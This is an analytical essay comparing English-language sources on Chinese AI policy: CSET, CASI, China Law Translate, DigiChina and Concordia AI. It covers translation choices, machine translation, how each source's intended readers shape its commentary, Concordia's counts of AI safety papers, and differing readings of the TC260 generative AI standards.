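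For technical terms and names, the best free reference is Murphy's *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary*, which he maintains with support from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory. Each of its more than 15,000 entries gives the Chinese term, an English translation, the pronunciation and the date of the last change, often with a note. Murphy lists alternatives, such as "Aliyun" for Alibaba Cloud, and marks uncertain translations as tentative, such as "360 Smart Brain", an AI model from the company 360 whose website has no English. The glossary is especially good for identifying companies, government programmes and pieces of technology, but less helpful with a word like 安全, whose translation depends on the sentence.

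### Do language models make these translations unnecessary?

Language models can translate a new Chinese regulation cheaply and in minutes, while some CSET translations appear more than a year after the original. *TransLaw* (2025) describes a system for translating Hong Kong court judgments in which three AI agents act as translator, annotator and proofreader, at far lower cost than professional translation. In *A Comparative Study on the Quality of English-Chinese Translation of Legal Texts*, Lijie Ding found that even older systems, ChatGPT and four online translation systems, translated ordinary legal prose satisfactorily from Chinese into English.

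Human translation is also an imperfect standard. Experienced people worked on the Model Law, yet the English version is missing a duty in Article 6 and a whole paragraph in Article 64. A current language model would probably catch both if asked to compare the Chinese and English article by article. It could also list every use of 安全 and explain the possible readings, which is more than CSET's note on the scholars' draft offers.

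One reason not to rely on models alone is that the evidence is limited. Yue Zhang, Beard and colleagues (2026), in *Automated evaluation of LLMs for effective machine translation of Mandarin Chinese*, point out that researchers have done little systematic assessment of translation quality. Human experts take a long time to judge translations, and new models keep arriving. Results for Hong Kong judgments also may not apply to mainland regulations, since Hong Kong has a different legal system.

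Better models will not remove the ambiguity in the Chinese. A model that translates 安全 as "security" rather than "safety" has made a choice, just as Concordia's translators did, and a reader who doesn't know that the word can mean either won't think to ask for the alternative. Two people using different models may also quote different English versions of the same article. A published translation gives them a common text and a named editor to whom they can report mistakes.

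Clear instructions can reduce some of these problems. QuantEcon's *Translation Glossary* describes a system that adds a list of 357 approved Chinese terms to every translation request sent to the AI model Claude, so that Claude uses those terms instead of its own. QuantEcon uses the list to translate into Chinese, but Murphy's glossary could serve the same purpose for translating from Chinese.

CSET already uses both methods. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Introducing Scout* describes a tool that finds Chinese articles on technology and offers one-click machine translations, while CSET still publishes edited translations of selected documents. This division is sensible because a current model is usually enough for finding out what a document contains. An edited translation with notes is still worth having for quoting a duty or a definition, and readers should use a model to check it against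 the Chinese.

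## Weighing the commentary and its intended readers

Few people have time to read a 96-article draft law or a 40-page standard, so many rely on commentary about it. Publishers choose what to emphasise in that commentary partly based on who they expect to read it.

### Whom each source addresses

CSET writes mainly for US policymakers and describes its job as giving decision-makers analysis of how emerging technologies affect security. The notes around its translations suit readers with little time. Its December 2025 snapshot on generative AI standards opens with the conclusion that the standards reflect the Chinese leadership's worries about AI output that the Communist Party dislikes, then gives each document one paragraph. CSET also doubts that companies rushing to release models will follow the standards, and criticises the standards body for withholding finished texts for months. It gives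 evidence for the delays but not for its doubt about compliance, a common problem with such short commentary.

CASI says it supports decision-makers in the US Department of Defense and across the government. Its readers need to know how Chinese officers think about war, so a military academy textbook can matter more to them than a binding regulation.

China Law Translate serves people who need the text of a rule, such as lawyers and legal scholars. Vendors use it too, as the Tech Jack Solutions brief on AI companions shows.

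DigiChina addresses specialists in technology policy, and many of them also write for it.

Concordia AI's English work is mainly for people concerned with AI safety. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, shared the first edition of its main report with other attendees at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) says the organisation then briefed more than a dozen others on the report, including Google DeepMind, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body for leading AI developers) and the Brookings Institution. Maxwell's *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (2026) reports that a Concordia delegation briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026. So Concordia reaches some of the same Washington think tanks as CSET, but also people who build AI models.

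### Forums and legal commentary

DigiChina often asks several specialists to comment on one document. In May 2025 it published eight specialists' views on what was new, old and missing in Xi Jinping's message on AI to the Politburo, one of the Party's top bodies. The contributors included Paul Triolo, Helen Toner of CSET and the writer Johanna Costigan. This format suits leaders' speeches because they repeat many set phrases, and specialists who have read the earlier speeches can point out new phrases that a reader couldn't identify from a translation alone.

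Experts differed over the Model Law in an earlier discussion, *Forum* (August 2023), which included Webster, Zhou and four other contributors. Jason Zhou, of Concordia, focused on the most advanced models. He pointed to a yearly report on "foundation models" by a mostly external body and to articles on human control, and saw some convergence between Chinese and international experts. Costigan liked the draft for nearly the opposite reason. She thought it treated AI as a product companies sell today, unlike the Western open letters about catastrophe.

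The other three were more interested in how the law would work. Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, warned that companies would struggle to reconcile it with their duties under data protection law. Mingli Shi doubted that a new national AI office could end disputes over jurisdiction unless existing agencies lost some authority. Qiheng Chen noticed that the draft made no separate provision for open-source models, whose developers may lack the money for constant compliance work.

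All five had some support in the text. But someone who read only Zhou's comment would probably overestimate how much of the Model Law is about extreme risks. DigiChina told readers that Concordia had also led the translation, so they could take that into account.

Daum's commentary has a narrower purpose. It usually compares what people say about a Chinese rule with the rule itself. His best-known subject is social credit. Since 2017 he has argued that, contrary to many foreign reports, there is no single government score for every Chinese citizen. The official plans mostly concern records of whether companies and people have broken existing laws, and blacklists such as the courts' list of people who refuse to pay judgments. Foreign reporters had confused these with Sesame Credit, a private scoring product from an Alibaba affiliate.

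This kind of commentary is excellent for correcting mistakes about what a rule requires. It is less informative about how officials use the rule, because a local government can apply a narrow blacklist harshly or to the wrong people.

### Concordia's reports on the state of AI safety

Concordia's *State of AI Safety in China* reports are the most ambitious commentary on this subject from any of the five sources. Concordia released the first on 23 October 2023, according to its *AI Safety in China #4*. The report ran to about 160 pages. Its purpose was to close a gap in international understanding of Chinese thinking and actions on AI safety, according to the executive summary reproduced in the forum post *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023).

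The May 2024 edition was a set of 107 slides, with main chapters on technical research, international governance, domestic governance, company practices, expert views and public opinion. Concordia AI's shorter review of 2024 kept all of these subjects except public opinion. The latest edition came out on 14 July 2026 with an interactive website.

Between editions, the newsletter reports new documents and events, often adding a paragraph headed "Implications", so readers can easily tell Concordia's account of a document from its opinion. The schedule has varied. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covered three months at once, partly because the staff had been busy with the French AI summit. In September and October 2026, an issue appeared about every two or three weeks.

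Concordia AI deliberately limited its 2024 report to severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models and from specialised systems in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. The report left out lethal autonomous weapons and the protection of AI systems against theft and most kinds of attack. Anyone interested in Chinese military AI therefore needs CSET or CASI.

For the chapter on research, Concordia collected papers and preprints to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. A paper had to study large models or AI models for science. Concordia then sorted the papers by subject:

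- **Alignment:** controlling what AI systems tend to do and making their actions benefit society.
- **Robustness:** keeping systems reliable when someone attacks or disturbs them.
- **Systemic safety:** wider problems such as cyberattacks, scientific misuse and deepfakes.
- **Monitoring:** testing models for dangerous abilities and explaining how they work inside.

Concordia also identified "key research groups". It looked at the last two or three names on each paper, since these people usually lead the work. A group qualified if one of its members was listed there on at least three papers in the dataset.

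The 2026 edition records 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). It lists 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab co-authored roughly one paper in ten.

| Period | Frontier safety papers per month | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 | Seven-month average |
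| November 2023 to April 2024 | Nearly 15 | Six-month average |
| June 2025 | About 36 | Single month |
| April 2026 | 57 | Single month |

### What a count of papers can show

The rise in the count from 6 to 57 in about three years is good evidence that more Chinese researchers are working on these problems, even allowing for some noise in the monthly figures. It is harder to say how much of the rise reflects a growing interest in safety, because AI research as a whole has grown too. The share of Chinese AI papers that concern safety would be a better measure.

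The result also depends on Concordia's definitions. Its rule about large models excludes many relevant studies of smaller ones. This is partly why interpretability, the study of how models work inside, looked weak in 2024. But the dataset includes work on watermarks and deepfakes, which has little to do with losing control of AI. One benchmark in the 2024 report tests for Chinese values such as harmony as well as standard kinds of harmlessness.

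Concordia also uses "Chinese" broadly. Its 11 key groups in 2024 included Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and a ByteDance team whose relevant researchers worked in the United States. The list had 13 groups in October 2023, but Concordia then tightened its criteria for inclusion, so the drop to 11 does not mean that interest declined.

Concordia tried to judge quality by whether the leading authors had won conference awards or ranked highly for citations. Eight of the 11 groups had at least one such author. Concordia concluded that their safety work was likely to be good, but admitted that the measures were "incomplete and lagging". This is fairly weak evidence, because a researcher can win an award for work on computer vision and then write a mediocre paper on AI safety.

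Most importantly, published research doesn't show what companies do with their own models. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the technology research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31, and for only nine at or before launch. Companies may have run other tests privately. Still, someone who knew only Concordia's count could easily think Chinese developers were much more open about safety than they are.

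The count also does not measure money or jobs. EconoTimes quotes Nick Corvino, who wrote an essay on the subject for the newsletter ChinaTalk, as saying that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". Their lack of funding is compatible with growth at universities and state-backed laboratories.

### Two readings of the generative AI standards

CSET and Concordia have both commented on the TC260 standards on generative AI, which makes the standards useful for comparing their viewpoints. CSET sees them mainly as a means of controlling content, but acknowledges that the February 2024 technical document also covers problems familiar in other countries, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data.

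Concordia is more interested in whether Chinese rules have come to cover severe risks. In her 2024 talk, Ng noted that the technical document gave advice about longer-term dangers, but that the first draft of the national standard omitted them. Concordia thus saw the document as a possible opening for frontier AI safety, but did not claim that it had lasted.

The technical document supports CSET on the main point. Its appendix lists 31 risks:

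| Category | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Content that violates "core socialist values" | 8 |
| Discrimination | 9 |
| Commercial violations | 5 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable output | 2 |

Providers must prepare at least 50 test questions for each risk in the first two categories, but only 20 for each of the others. Longer-term dangers, such as self-replication and biological weapons, are not on the list and appear only in a general instruction to be careful. That instruction requires no test, so a company could pass the assessment without checking whether its model could help someone make a weapon.

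CSET's description of the draft national standard is still somewhat slanted. Its examples of content "the Communist Party finds objectionable" include pornography, hate speech, defamation and copyright infringement, which many democracies also restrict. The standard does cover how models should answer questions about China's political system and history. But an American official who read only CSET's summary might think that nearly the whole standard was about protecting the Party, and would miss the longer-term dangers, which appear only in the full translation.

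Other observers mostly agree with CSET about the political purpose. Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) cites a July 2026 report that found political requirements increasingly embedded in the technical standards. In *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), China Media Project welcomes dialogue about catastrophic risks but argues that parts of the Chinese state's approach to AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

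CSET is the better guide to what these standards mainly require, while Concordia is more useful for spotting what might come next. In September 2026, Concordia's newsletter covered a warning from China's AI regulator about loss of control and biological risks, and then the third version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. Such texts show that officials are still thinking about severe risks, but a warning is much weaker than a test a model has to pass.

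CSET and Concordia also disagree about how far companies will follow the standards. CSET finds this unclear, while Ng's account of the registration process suggests that companies have little choice. Her argument is more convincing for chatbots offered to the Chinese public, since their providers must register, but CSET's doubt is more reasonable for models that a company only releases for download.

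### How far viewpoint undermines the commentary

Concordia has a conflict of interest, because it takes part in the field it describes. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, it worked with Shanghai AI Lab in July 2025 on the lab's strategy for reducing severe risks. The lab's director chairs TC260's AI safety group, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports, and Concordia joined that group in 2026. When Concordia praises Chinese safety research or standards, it may therefore be praising a partner's work.

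It has also held its own forums at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's main AI gathering, in 2025 and 2026. Wang and Gao (2026), of the state broadcaster, reported in *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* that the 2026 safety forum brought together more than 20 experts and released five pieces of research. An organisation that depends on such access has good reason to avoid offending Chinese officials.

In Concordia's defence, its access helps it notice documents and people that outsiders would miss, and it publishes findings that an organisation that only wanted to make China look good would leave out. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that models' safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* covered a state-affiliated think tank's view that loss of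 control was only a medium-to-low priority, and its finding that most coding models lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

Readers can generally rely on Concordia for what a document contains, but should be more careful with its broader claims about convergence between China and the West. Concordia wants international cooperation, and evidence of shared concern helps make the case for it. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) introduces an interview with Ng and Tse by saying that China's government and AI community are well aware of the risks and that international coordination is "therefore quite possible". That inference is too hasty, because two governments can both worry about a risk and still refuse limits on their own companies.

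CSET and CASI have the opposite problem, because they choose documents with US security in mind. A reader who relied on them alone would see many plans for military and industrial strength and might conclude that China cared about little else. Full translations help, because readers can check CSET's introduction against the text and reject it. CSET also translates documents on subjects such as AI teaching in schools. But even perfect translations can't correct for documents that nobody chose to translate, so it is worth comparing CSET's list with Concordia's newsletter before drawing conclusions about China's overall priorities.

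All five share a more basic limitation, in that published texts often reveal little about enforcement. In the 2023 forum, Dorwart noted that China's privacy law already restricted harmful automated decisions but that, to his knowledge, the authorities had not enforced those provisions. Voluntary promises are weaker still. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, although compliance was patchy elsewhere too. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) includes the view that Chinese regulators concentrate on content and that laboratories treat safety largely as compliance.

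Texts are still worth studying because they show what officials want and what they could punish. Concordia's model tests add some evidence about the systems themselves. But to find out whether regulators enforce a rule, readers need records of fines, court judgments and services the authorities have shut down.
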